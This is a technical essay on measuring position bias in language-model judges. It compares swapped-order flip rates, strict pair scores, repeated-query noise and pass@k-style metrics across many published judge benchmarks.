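Including the consistent pairs can hide position bias. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models judged all 190 pairs of 20 short writing samples in both orders. The original analysis tested whether each judge chose the first text half the time, treating all 380 verdicts as independent. The software now compares the number of pairs where the judge chose the first text in both orders with the number where it chose the second text in both.

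The published summaries are enough to reconstruct the flips for the old data, assuming every pair got a valid verdict in both orders. A consistent pair contributes one choice of the first text and one of the second, so subtracting half the consistency from the share of first-text choices gives the share of pairs on which the judge chose the first text twice. Each p-value below is the chance that a judge with no preference would produce a result at least this uneven.

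| Judge | First text twice | Second text twice | p-value, all 380 verdicts | p-value, flips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 9 | 0.878 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 12 | 0.330 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 0.002 | under 0.000001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 1 | 0.003 | under 0.000001 |

These rows are for one prompt, with extended reasoning off for Claude and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 chose the second text in 12 of its 14 flips, though it chose the first text 47.4% of the time overall. The original test did not detect this bias because it treated the 352 verdicts from consistent pairs as coin tosses, when those verdicts always split evenly between the first and second text.

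The flips-only p-values are still somewhat too small because each text appears in 19 pairs, so one odd text could cause several flips. That is unlikely to explain all 31 flips going in the same direction, but it could matter for a split of 12 to 2.

### Biases that cancel

McNemar's test and the position gap measure only the net direction of bias, so they can miss biases that cancel out across questions. Suppose a judge with skill d = 1 has a bias of 2 toward A on half the questions and the same bias toward B on the other half. It is 61% accurate whether the correct answer is in position A or B, so the position gap is zero, and its flips split evenly between favoring A and favoring B. Yet it flips on about 71% of pairs, and its strict score is 26%.

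The same limitation applies to "preference fairness", a measure that Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, introduced in a study of 15 judges. It runs from −1, when a judge picks the first answer every time, to 1, when it always picks the second. To calculate it, let f be the number of flips toward the first answer and s the number toward the second. Each count is weighted by its share of all flips:

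s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f) = (s² − f²)/(s + f) = s − f

The weights cancel, leaving the difference between the counts. Shi and colleagues rescale this difference to run from −1 to 1. For the 200-pair judge, the difference is 10 − 34 = −24, and dividing by 200 gives −0.12. In a forced choice with a known correct answer, preference fairness is therefore the position gap with its sign reversed.

A judge can have a fairness score near zero and still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. On MT-Bench questions where it had to choose one of two answers, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.02 but changed its choice on 25% of pairs. Random variation probably explains only part of this. When Shi and colleagues ran a smaller set of prompts three times each, the most common verdict made up 94% of the runs on average, which implies that two identical requests would disagree about 12% of the time.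 Many of the remaining changes probably occurred because the judge favored the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

A judge's bias can also change with the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench but 0.22 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The 0.22 is a clear bias toward the second answer. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench. Pooling tasks on which a judge favors different positions would make it look fairer than it is.

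*The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* shows how opposite biases in people can cancel out in the average. Participants were right 48.8% of the time when the target was in the first interval and 50.9% when it was in the second, so they seemed to have almost no bias. But they tended to repeat a choice that had just been right. After correctly choosing the first interval on the previous trial, they were right 58.6% of the time when the target was in the first interval again and 43.5% when it was in the second. After correctly choosing the second, they were right 37.9% and 58.0% of the time, respectively. A judge that sees each prompt in a fresh context can't be influenced by its previous choice, but splitting its results by subject or answer length could expose other biases that cancel out.

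The total flip rate is another check, and biases in opposite directions can't cancel out in it. A judge with no order effect flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%, so a flip rate clearly above 50% shows that order matters, even if the flips split evenly. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the least consistent judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, flipped on 53% of 1,200 pairs, which is just high enough to suggest an order effect by this check alone.

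If the judge may also call a tie, the limit rises to two thirds, the rate for a judge that picks at random among three equally likely verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 answer pairs. Unless unreadable outputs inflated that figure, it is too high for random variation alone, with or without ties. The paper's rates for Qwen3-4B (44.4%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (25.3%) are low enough that random variation alone could explain them, so they don't show whether those judges have position bias.

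## Random variation, repeated attempts and the cost of the second order

Because a judge samples its verdicts, it has one probability of being right when the correct answer is at A and another when the correct answer is at B. One attempt in each order gives a single sample for each probability. Repeating the prompts gives better estimates of both and shows how much of a flip rate is due to random variation.

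### Estimating Pass@1 for a pair

If a judge gets a prompt right c times in n attempts, c/n estimates its Pass@1 on that prompt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, calculate this rate for each task separately and then average over tasks. A swapped pair needs one more step, because the judge has to be right in both orders. The tester multiplies the two rates for each pair and then averages the products:

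strict pair score = (1/|P|) × Σ (c_A / n_A) × (c_B / n_B)

Here the judge was right c_A times in n_A attempts with the correct answer at A, and c_B times in n_B attempts with it at B. Suppose it was right in 3 of 4 attempts at A and 2 of 4 at B. The product of the two rates is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. Counting gives the same result, because both attempts are right in 6 of the 16 ways to pair one attempt at A with one at B.

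The product is an unbiased estimate as long as the attempts in the two orders are independent, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) contains a similar proof for combining runs from several coding agents on the same task.

The judge's accuracies in the two orders have to be multiplied for each question before averaging across questions. Suppose a test has two questions, and in either order the judge is always right on the first and right half the time on the second. Its chance of being right in both orders is 100% on the first question and 25% on the second, so its strict score is 62.5%. Averaging first gives 75% accuracy in each order, and 75% × 75% is only 56.25%. That calculation includes cases where the judge gets the easy question in one order and the hard question in the other, which can't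 happen because both orders of a swapped pair use the same question.

The missing 6.25 points are the covariance between the judge's success rates in the two orders. Differences in difficulty usually make this covariance positive, as they did for the 200-pair judge, but it can also be negative. A judge that always outputs A on half the questions and B on the rest is right 50% of the time in each order, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but its strict score is zero.

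### One success or all of them

The notation Pass@1 comes from a family of scores in which a model gets several tries. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in their paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and their estimate from n attempts with c successes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

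where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all failed.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but it is a poor measure of reliability. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. The share of successful attempts rose from 47.9% to 62.4% on banking support, and also rose in the other four kinds of business. But with five tries per task, the two versions were no longer statistically distinguishable overall, and with twenty they were almost identical.

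The opposite score, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. The usual estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n attempts. If a judge is right in 2 of 4 attempts, only one of the 6 possible pairs of attempts has both right, so pass^2 is about 17%. Squaring the success rate gives 25%, which is too high because it also pairs each successful attempt with itself. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business tasks above, still reports the success rate raised to the power k, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Multiplying the success rates for the two orders of a swapped pair doesn't pair any attempt with itself, because the two rates come from separate runs.

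The strict pair score resembles pass^2, except that its two attempts use different prompts, and this difference exposes position bias. The last column below shows the result of running the same prompt five times and then averaging over the two orders.

| Judge | Right in at least one order | Right in both orders | pass^5 on a fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 75% | 25% | 3% |

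A judge that always picks A gets a perfect score if one success across the two orders is enough. Under pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed, it still does far better than a coin flip, because it always gives the same answer and that answer is correct half the time. Repeated attempts therefore can't replace swapping the answers, however strictly successes are counted.

### Telling order effects from noise

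The direction of the flips can reveal a net bias, but not how much of the flip rate is noise. To control for noise, the tester re-queries the judge with the identical prompt, keeping the answers in the same order.

For a forced choice, let r be the judge's probability of choosing the correct answer when that answer is in position A, and s the probability when it is in position B.

- After a swap, the judge changes its answer with probability r(1 − s) + s(1 − r).
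- After a re-query, it changes with probability 2r(1 − r) in the first order and 2s(1 − s) in the second, which average r(1 − r) + s(1 − s).

Subtracting the re-query rate from the flip rate leaves r² − 2rs + s², or (r − s)², for each question. Averaged over questions, this is the mean squared shift in probability that the swap causes. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is at A and 40% when it is at B flips on 58% of swaps and changes on 33% of re-queries. The difference is 25 percentage points, or 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 shift in probability. Because squares can't be negative, a bias toward A on some questions and toward B on others doesn't cancel out in this measure, although it does in the position gap.

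In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) compared the effects of swapping and identical re-queries on judges of image editing. Each judge saw an original image, an editing instruction and two edited versions, and answered A, B or tie. They used 616 pairs of edits and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Swapping the edited images reversed Qwen3.5's preference on 60.9% of pairs, while identical re-queries reversed it on 10.5%. If noise was similar in both orders, and leaving ties aside, swapping typically shifted the probability that Qwen3.5 preferred a given edit by about 0.7.

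Among the five main judges, re-query reversals ranged from 1.0% to 10.5%. The next table uses a slightly broader measure for swaps, which also counts changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Verdict changed after a swap |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o, in the VIEScore setup | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 64.8% |

The team had set aside a sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, in advance as a replication. It reversed its verdict on 45.5% of swaps and 1.2% of re-queries. This is a cleaner case than Qwen3.5 because Qwen3-VL-32B's verdicts hardly varied when the order was fixed.

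Shi and colleagues ran a sample of their prompts three times at temperature 1 and measured the share of runs that gave the most common verdict for each prompt. They call the average of these shares "repetition stability". Its values were generally above 0.85, so they concluded that the position bias of capable judges isn't random variation.

The scale makes judges look steadier than they are. With three runs and two options, the most common verdict always makes up at least two thirds of the runs, and a judge that tosses a coin scores 0.75 on average. Each prompt with a two-to-one split lowers its own stability by a third, and two of its three possible pairs of runs disagree. The chance that two identical requests disagree is therefore twice the shortfall from 1, which makes a stability of 0.85 equal to 30% disagreement. Converted this way, the MT-Bench figures can stand beside the flip rates:

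| Judge | Repetition stability | Two identical requests disagree | Flips after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 6% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% |

Order clearly accounts for most of the flips by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but for o1-mini, noise alone would produce nearly as many flips as the swap did. The stability figures also come from a small sample (576 runs per judge, compared with 4,800 for the flip rates), so a difference of four points is weak evidence of an order effect.

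### Fifty trials per question

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated verdicts many more times on far fewer questions. The study had 29 tasks in ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics, and each task had two good answers of similar quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.

Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of a question's 50 trials that differ from the most common outcome, with ties counted as an outcome. It averaged 13.6%, but the two judges' medians were only 4% and 6%, and each judge had eight questions above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which means the most common outcome occurred in only 44% of trials. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one question still had a flip rate of 50%.

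The paper describes these as repeated identical evaluations, but its method randomizes the order of the answers from trial to trial. The 13.6% therefore mixes noise with order effects. A judge that always chose the first answer would split its 50 trials roughly evenly between the two answers, as if it were choosing at random, even though it would pick the same answer every time if the order stayed fixed.

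The same design complicates the paper's finding of position bias. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, "Response A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But if order was random and the trials were counted by answer, Response A's wins don't show a preference for the first position. If they were counted by letter, a judge with a firm preference for one answer would have a flip rate near 50%, and most questions had rates far below that. GPT-4o-mini also wrote every Response A, so it may have favored its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

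The study's estimates of how many votes a stable verdict takes are more useful. A single trial matched the majority verdict of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Using the majority of three trials raised agreement to about 90%, and using eleven raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own long-run majority, which may be wrong.

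Majority voting within each order can make a position bias worse. The judge that is right 90% of the time at A and 40% at B is right in both orders 36% of the time with one attempt in each. If it instead votes eleven times in each order and the majority decides, it is almost certain to be right at A, but the majority is right at B only about 25% of the time, so its strict score falls to about 25%. Voting removes the random variation that sometimes produced a right answer at B despite the bias. A score based on majorities is also no longer Pass@1, and a tester who reports one should give the number of votes.

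### How many pairs a test needs

Running a swapped pair many times still tests only one question. For a strict score p on M independent pairs, with one attempt in each order, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/M), and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. With 350 pairs, the size of the JudgeBench set of paired answers, and a strict score of 55%:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 350) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

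A margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 pairs, close to the size of the test sets that Singh and colleagues used.

Extra attempts narrow the margin only so far. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average success rate into two parts:

variance = (τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N) / M

Here ρ is the success probability on a given task, τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, N is the number of attempts per task and M is the number of tasks. More attempts per task shrink the second part but don't change τ². In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 tasks gave 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of about 2.9.

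For swapped pairs, ρ is the chance that the judge is right in both orders. If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same prompt, ρ would be 0 or 1 for each pair, and the margin of 5.2 points would stay the same however often the tester repeated the prompts. If ρ were 55% for every pair, repetition could shrink the margin almost to nothing. Real judges fall between these two cases, and re-querying a small sample shows which is closer.

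The formula also assumes that the pairs are unrelated. When several pairs use the same question, it is safer to calculate uncertainty with the question as the unit. Huang and colleagues similarly kept all the edits of one image and instruction together when calculating uncertainty in their comparison with human ratings.

### Whether to pay for both orders

Asking every question twice doubles the cost, and in 2024 two groups gave opposite advice on whether to do it. Both studied debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually a weaker model or a person, reads the transcript and picks one.

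Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommended judging every transcript in both answer orders. Swapping the answers could change a judge's accuracy dramatically, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried the recommendation on nine sets of questions. Using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance. Judges often favored a position, and the average position they chose stayed the same. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concluded that randomizing the order was enough.

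How each study ordered the answers explains much of the disagreement. According to a footnote, when Khan and colleagues used a single order, they always put the correct answer first. This raises the score of a judge that favors first answers, and adding the other order corrects it. Kenton and colleagues had randomized the order from the start, so adding the second order could change their averages only slightly.

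The experiment by Kenton and colleagues also can't show how often a verdict depends on order, because they generated new debates for the reversed order. If the judge changes its verdict after reading a new debate, the new arguments may be the reason. Khan and colleagues instead showed the judge the original debates with the answers swapped.

The advice to randomize the order is right for measuring average accuracy. The table compares two ways of using 400 calls to the judge from the 200-pair example. That judge has an accuracy of 77% in one order and 65% in the other, a strict score of 60% and a flip rate of 22%. The entries are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

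| Quantity | 200 questions in both orders | 400 questions in one order each |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Position gap | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Strict pair score | 6.8 | Not measurable |
| Flip rate | 5.7 | Not measurable |

The second column assumes that the correct answer is at A in half of the 400 questions. Adding new questions improves the estimate of average accuracy more than repeating old ones in the second order. With 200 questions in one order each, the margin would be about 6.2 points, so adding the second order helps modestly, much as Kenton and colleagues found. The position gap is easier to measure with pairs because they show how the judge does on the same question in both orders.

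Using a single order has one clear advantage when the judges are people, because they remember questions they have already seen. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) balanced the speaking order across debates. In 369 judgments, people were right 63% of the time when the side arguing for the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That is good evidence of a 22-point average advantage for speaking first. But the strict score, the share of debates that people would get right in both orders, could be anything from 4% (63% + 41% − 100%) to 41%, the lower of the two accuracies.

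For a developer ranking ten models by average win rate, it is usually more useful to judge another question, with the order randomized, than to judge the same pair again with the order swapped. Judging both orders is easier to justify for someone who needs to trust individual verdicts, for instance to label training data or choose an answer to show a user. In the image-editing audit, Kimi K2.5 picked a winner on 97.7% of pairs when it saw one order, and agreed with people on 87.8% of those. Both orders gave the same winner on 79.4% of pairs, and agreement with people on those was 92.8%. These pairs were probably easier, so keeping only them selects better verdicts without improving the judge. With Qwen3.5, the same filter kept only 31.1% of pairs, and agreement with people fell from 49.9% in one order to 36.7% on the pairs it kept.

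Requesting the second order only when the judge seems unsure could save money, but it would miss some reversals. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally less confident, judging by its letter probabilities, when a swap changed its verdict. But in 25% of cases it stayed more than 98% confident even though it had reversed its verdict.

To calculate a strict pair score, the tester has to run every question in both orders. The tester can limit repeat requests to a sample, as Shi and colleagues did. For a test of 350 pairs, repeating 50 of them in each order adds 100 calls to the original 700. That is enough to distinguish a judge whose verdicts change on 1% of identical requests from one whose verdicts change on 20%.

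## What swapped pairs show when the correct answer is known

In published results that include both scores, the strict pair score falls below average accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a point, for the strongest reasoning models on law school admission questions, to about 26 points, for a small model judging hard reasoning problems. The two scores rank judges in mostly the same order, but judges with similar scores can switch places.

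### One benchmark, several scoring rules

JudgeBench is useful for seeing how much the scoring rule matters, because several groups have used different rules to score judges on its main set of 350 answer pairs. Tan and colleagues drew the questions from knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair.

*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested each pair in only one order, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, told to reply with just a letter, was right on 64.6% of the pairs. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) required a correct verdict in both orders, and CompassJudger-7B, a small open model trained for judging, scored 49.1%. The 15.5-point gap doesn't measure how much better Claude was, because *J4R* used a stricter scoring rule.

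But Xu and colleagues also report that CompassJudger was consistent on 68.9% of the pairs and flipped on the other 31.1%. Adding half the flip rate to the strict score gives an average accuracy of 49.1% + 15.6% = 64.7%. That is almost exactly Claude's score, so the scoring rule alone could explain the 15-point gap. The two judges may still differ in quality, since Claude's strict score could be anywhere from about 29% to 65%.

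Morandi raised Claude's score to 78.6% with a longer procedure. The model explains the topic to a non-expert before deciding, does this ten times, and then reviews the ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1 got 74.9% under the strict rule, so its average accuracy could be anywhere from 74.9% to 87.4%. Claude's score falls within that range, so these figures don't show which judge is better. They also don't show whether the procedure made Claude's verdicts less dependent on order. Morandi expects position effects to persist, because the same model makes the attempts and reviews them.

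*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested "decision models", which return a choice without writing out an evaluation, and averaged their accuracy over the two orders. Four of them scored between 81.1% and 84.6% on the 350 pairs. OpenAI's o1 scored 83.7% under Xu and colleagues' strict scoring, so its average over the two orders could be as high as 91.9%. The decision models scored lower, between 73.7% and 78.3%, on another 270 JudgeBench pairs that a Claude model wrote. A JudgeBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule and the set of pairs.

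Judges with similar strict scores can also have very different abilities. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that relies on the similarity between numerical representations of texts. The judge flipped on only 0.02% of items across the paper's benchmarks, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.5%, indistinguishable from chance. With so few flips, its strict score must also be about 47.5%, close to CompassJudger's 49.1%, but CompassJudger chose the correct answer in about 65% of its verdicts.

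### How far the strict score falls

*Becoming Experienced Judges* reports single-order accuracy, consistency and the strict score. Each judge received a plain, fixed prompt with an image, a question and two written answers. The tests used 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Test and judge | Accuracy in one random order | Order consistency | Strict pair score |
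|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 88.8% | 69.6% |
| VL-RewardBench: GPT-4.1 | 62.9% | 80.1% | 52.9% |
| VL-RewardBench: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3% | 49.0% | 32.7% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: GPT-4.1 | 80.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% | 48.2% | 41.9% |

The strict score is 4 to 6 points below accuracy for Gemini, 6 to 10 for GPT-4.1 and 12 to 15 for Claude. The three judges rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them are wider on the strict score.

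Claude's figures don't add up for a forced choice, though. On VL-RewardBench, its strict score and consistency imply an average accuracy of 32.7% + 25.5% = 58.2%, but its reported accuracy was 47.3%. Choosing one order at random for each pair couldn't produce an 11-point difference on 1,247 pairs. The second test has a similar discrepancy, with an implied accuracy of 67.8% and a reported accuracy of 54.0%. The most likely explanation is that many of Claude's outputs had no usable verdict. If those outputs count as inconsistent, they would affect about 22% of pairs on the first test and 28% on the second. Claude's low consistency would then be partly a formatting problem, and its true sensitivity to order would be lower than the table suggests.

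GPT-4.1's figures fit the formula well. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised its strict score by only 0.8 points on the first test and 2.2 on the second, so random variation probably explains few of its flips.

The study focuses on a method in which GPT-4.1 revises its own judging instructions as it works through a test. The full version revises them after every batch of four pairs. The selective version first judges every pair in both orders with the plain prompt, then applies the method only to pairs where the verdicts disagree. On VL-RewardBench, the full version was more accurate in one order, at 74.5% against 67.6% for the selective version. Under strict scoring the two scored about the same, at 64.6% and 64.8%, because the selective version was consistent on 94.0% of pairs and the full version on 80.5%.

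Part of that consistency comes from the procedure. The selective version keeps every verdict that was consistent the first time and judges only the other pairs again. This can raise the number of consistent pairs but never lower it, so the version's strict score is not Pass@1.

### Which judges change places

Xu and colleagues built a larger test, ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483 answer pairs covering maths, multi-step deduction, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For each question, they paired the correct and incorrect answers that were closest in length, so a judge would gain little by favoring longer answers.

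They report strict scores and consistency. The other two columns follow from those, assuming that every verdict was readable. The prompt didn't allow ties.

| Judge | Strict pair score | Order consistency | Average accuracy | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.1% | 87.5% | 79.3% | 14.4% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 13.5% |
| o3-mini | 65.1% | 83.4% | 73.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 81.7% | 68.8% | 22.1% |
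| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 73.5% | 58.5% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 48.9% | 49.8% | 24.6% |

GPT-4.1 is about one point ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on the strict score, which is within sampling error, but DeepSeek-R1 is three points ahead on average accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 more often changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, while GPT-4.1 more often prefers the wrong answer in both orders. Someone who needs verdicts that don't depend on order has little reason to prefer either judge. DeepSeek-R1 looks better for ranking models over many comparisons in random order.

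The same reversal occurs lower in the full list. RM-R1-32B, a model trained for judging, has a lower strict score than DeepSeek-V3 (46.4% against 49.3%) but a slightly higher average (63.2% against 62.0%). In both cases, the two models' strict scores are within three points of each other. Larger differences, such as o1's lead over GPT-4o, appear under either score.

### Whether inconsistent judges are guessing

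Xu and colleagues measured the consistency of 11 judges on JudgeBench, which focuses on reasoning, and on three sets that don't, which cover helpfulness and safety, long answers to open questions, and summaries. Consistency fell as the tasks got harder and was very poor on JudgeBench. They interpret this inconsistency as a sign that the judges guess at random.

The ReasoningJudgeBench figures allow a rough check. If a judge picks the correct answer in both orders for a share k of the pairs, and picks at random in each order for the rest, its average accuracy and order consistency both equal k + (1 − k)/2.

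The two figures are nearly equal for Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores are close to chance, and for DeepSeek-R1, whose scores would fit a judge that can identify the correct answer in about 44% of pairs and guesses on the rest. This doesn't prove that either model was guessing, because a mixture of position bias and errors that persist in both orders can give the same totals.

GPT-4o's results don't fit the guessing explanation. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, its average accuracy of 58.5% would mean that it knew 17% and guessed on 83%. It would then be consistent on 58.5% of pairs and wrong in both orders on about 21%. It was actually consistent on 73.5% and wrong in both orders on 28%. Much of its error came from a stable preference for incorrect answers. GPT-4.1 and the three OpenAI reasoning models are also more consistent than guessing would predict. The judges do have low consistency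 on hard questions, but guessing explains the results of only some of them.

### Judging code

Unit tests provide a particularly reliable answer key. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had strong models answer problems from coding competitions, then ran the answers against tests. They paired answers that passed every test with answers that failed at least one. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs: 2,103 for writing code, 2,409 for repairing it, and 840 in which the judge picks the correct test case.

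Twenty-six judges had to choose one answer from each pair without running any code. Each judge's reported score is its average over both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at 82.1%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 79.9%. Most models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 60%, on a test where guessing gets 50%.

Accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. The strict score can't exceed accuracy in the worse order, so a judge with a 14-point gap must have a strict score at least 7 points below its average accuracy across the two orders. The difference is larger if the judge gets some pairs right only in the worse order.

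Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias and the highest accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B judged new code better when the correct answer came first, but judged repairs better when it came second.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that position bias does more harm when a correct answer has to win comparisons with several incorrect ones. They sampled five programs per problem, paired correct programs with all the incorrect ones, and alternated the position of the correct program. The judge succeeded only if it always chose the correct program. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had almost equal averages on ordinary code-writing pairs, 72.9% and 72.4%, but AceReason did worse on this test. It scored 29.9% against Qwen's 37.2% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 61.1% against 65.2% on programs by Claude 3.7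 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues say AceReason's position bias is the likely reason.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Two judges each pick the correct program on half the problems and guess on the rest. To succeed on a problem, a judge must pick the correct program over each of four incorrect ones, with the correct program appearing first in two comparisons and second in the other two. A judge that guesses at random on the remaining problems gets all four comparisons right on one in sixteen of those problems, so it succeeds on 53% of problems overall. A judge that guesses by always picking the first program can't get all four right, so it succeeds on only 50%. Both average 75% accuracy on single comparisons.

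A 3-point loss in such an extreme case suggests that position bias explains only part of AceReason's deficit. RM-R1-32B's score on the Gemini programs also fits this explanation poorly. The model steadily prefers the second answer and averages only 65.8% on code-writing pairs, but it scored 39.4% on the Gemini programs, ahead of both AceReason and Qwen3-14B. It did poorly on the Claude programs, at 51.0%. The mechanism is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

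### Predicting which paper gets more citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two scientific papers had more citations. The papers in each pair were from the same field and published around the same time, and the models saw their titles, abstracts and publication dates. Citation counts give this question a definite answer, though they are an imperfect measure of a paper's value.

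Tong and colleagues tested eight open models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for naming the more cited paper. The main test has 1,000 pairs, and a model gets credit only if it is right in both orders.

| Model | Strict pair score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 76.6% |
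| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% |

The smallest model started with a strict score of 5.3%, far below the 25% that coin tosses would get, so ignorance alone can't explain its score. It must have had a strong position bias, many unreadable outputs, or both. A strict score that low also means its average accuracy was at most 52.7%, so it had little or no measurable skill.

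After training, the model's average must have been between 61.9% and 81.0%. If it started near 50%, as a judge with extreme position bias would, its average rose by 12 to 31 points while its strict score rose by 57. Much of the strict gain must therefore have come from more consistent or more readable verdicts. In a separate run, the same model trained only on computer science papers, and its strict score on maths papers rose from 6.4% to 63.2%, which fits this account.

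For Qwen3-4B, we can't tell from the strict scores alone whether average accuracy increased, because it could have been as high as 79.1% before training and as low as 77.3% after. The 79.1% figure would require the untrained model never to have been wrong in both orders, which is very unlikely, but reporting average accuracy as well would have shown whether it rose. The strict improvement held up on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, where Qwen3-4B rose from 64.7% to 80.9%.

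Tong and colleagues also tested larger models without this training. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%, MiniMax-M3 78.5%, GLM-5.1 76.4% and DeepSeek-v3.2 68.7%. The trained Qwen3-30B was one point ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is too small a lead to mean much on 1,000 pairs. Even a model as recent as GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on about 18% of pairs, but without its consistency score we can't tell how many of those failures were flips and how many were the same wrong choice in both orders.

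### Reasoning models with little order effect

The law school admission test study, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the order of the answer options had almost no effect on strong reasoning models. Besides the 77 recent questions, it used 1,037 from ten older tests. Eight models answered each question twice, once with its five options in the original order and once in a shuffled order.

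The published counts give the share of questions that each model got right both times:

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 57.1% | 42.2% |

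These figures resemble strict pair scores, but a random shuffle leaves about a fifth of the correct answers at their original letter. A model could also favor one letter and still score about the same in both orders, because the correct answers are spread over all five letters each time. The better evidence against a favorite letter is that the models' choices didn't differ significantly from an even spread over A to E.

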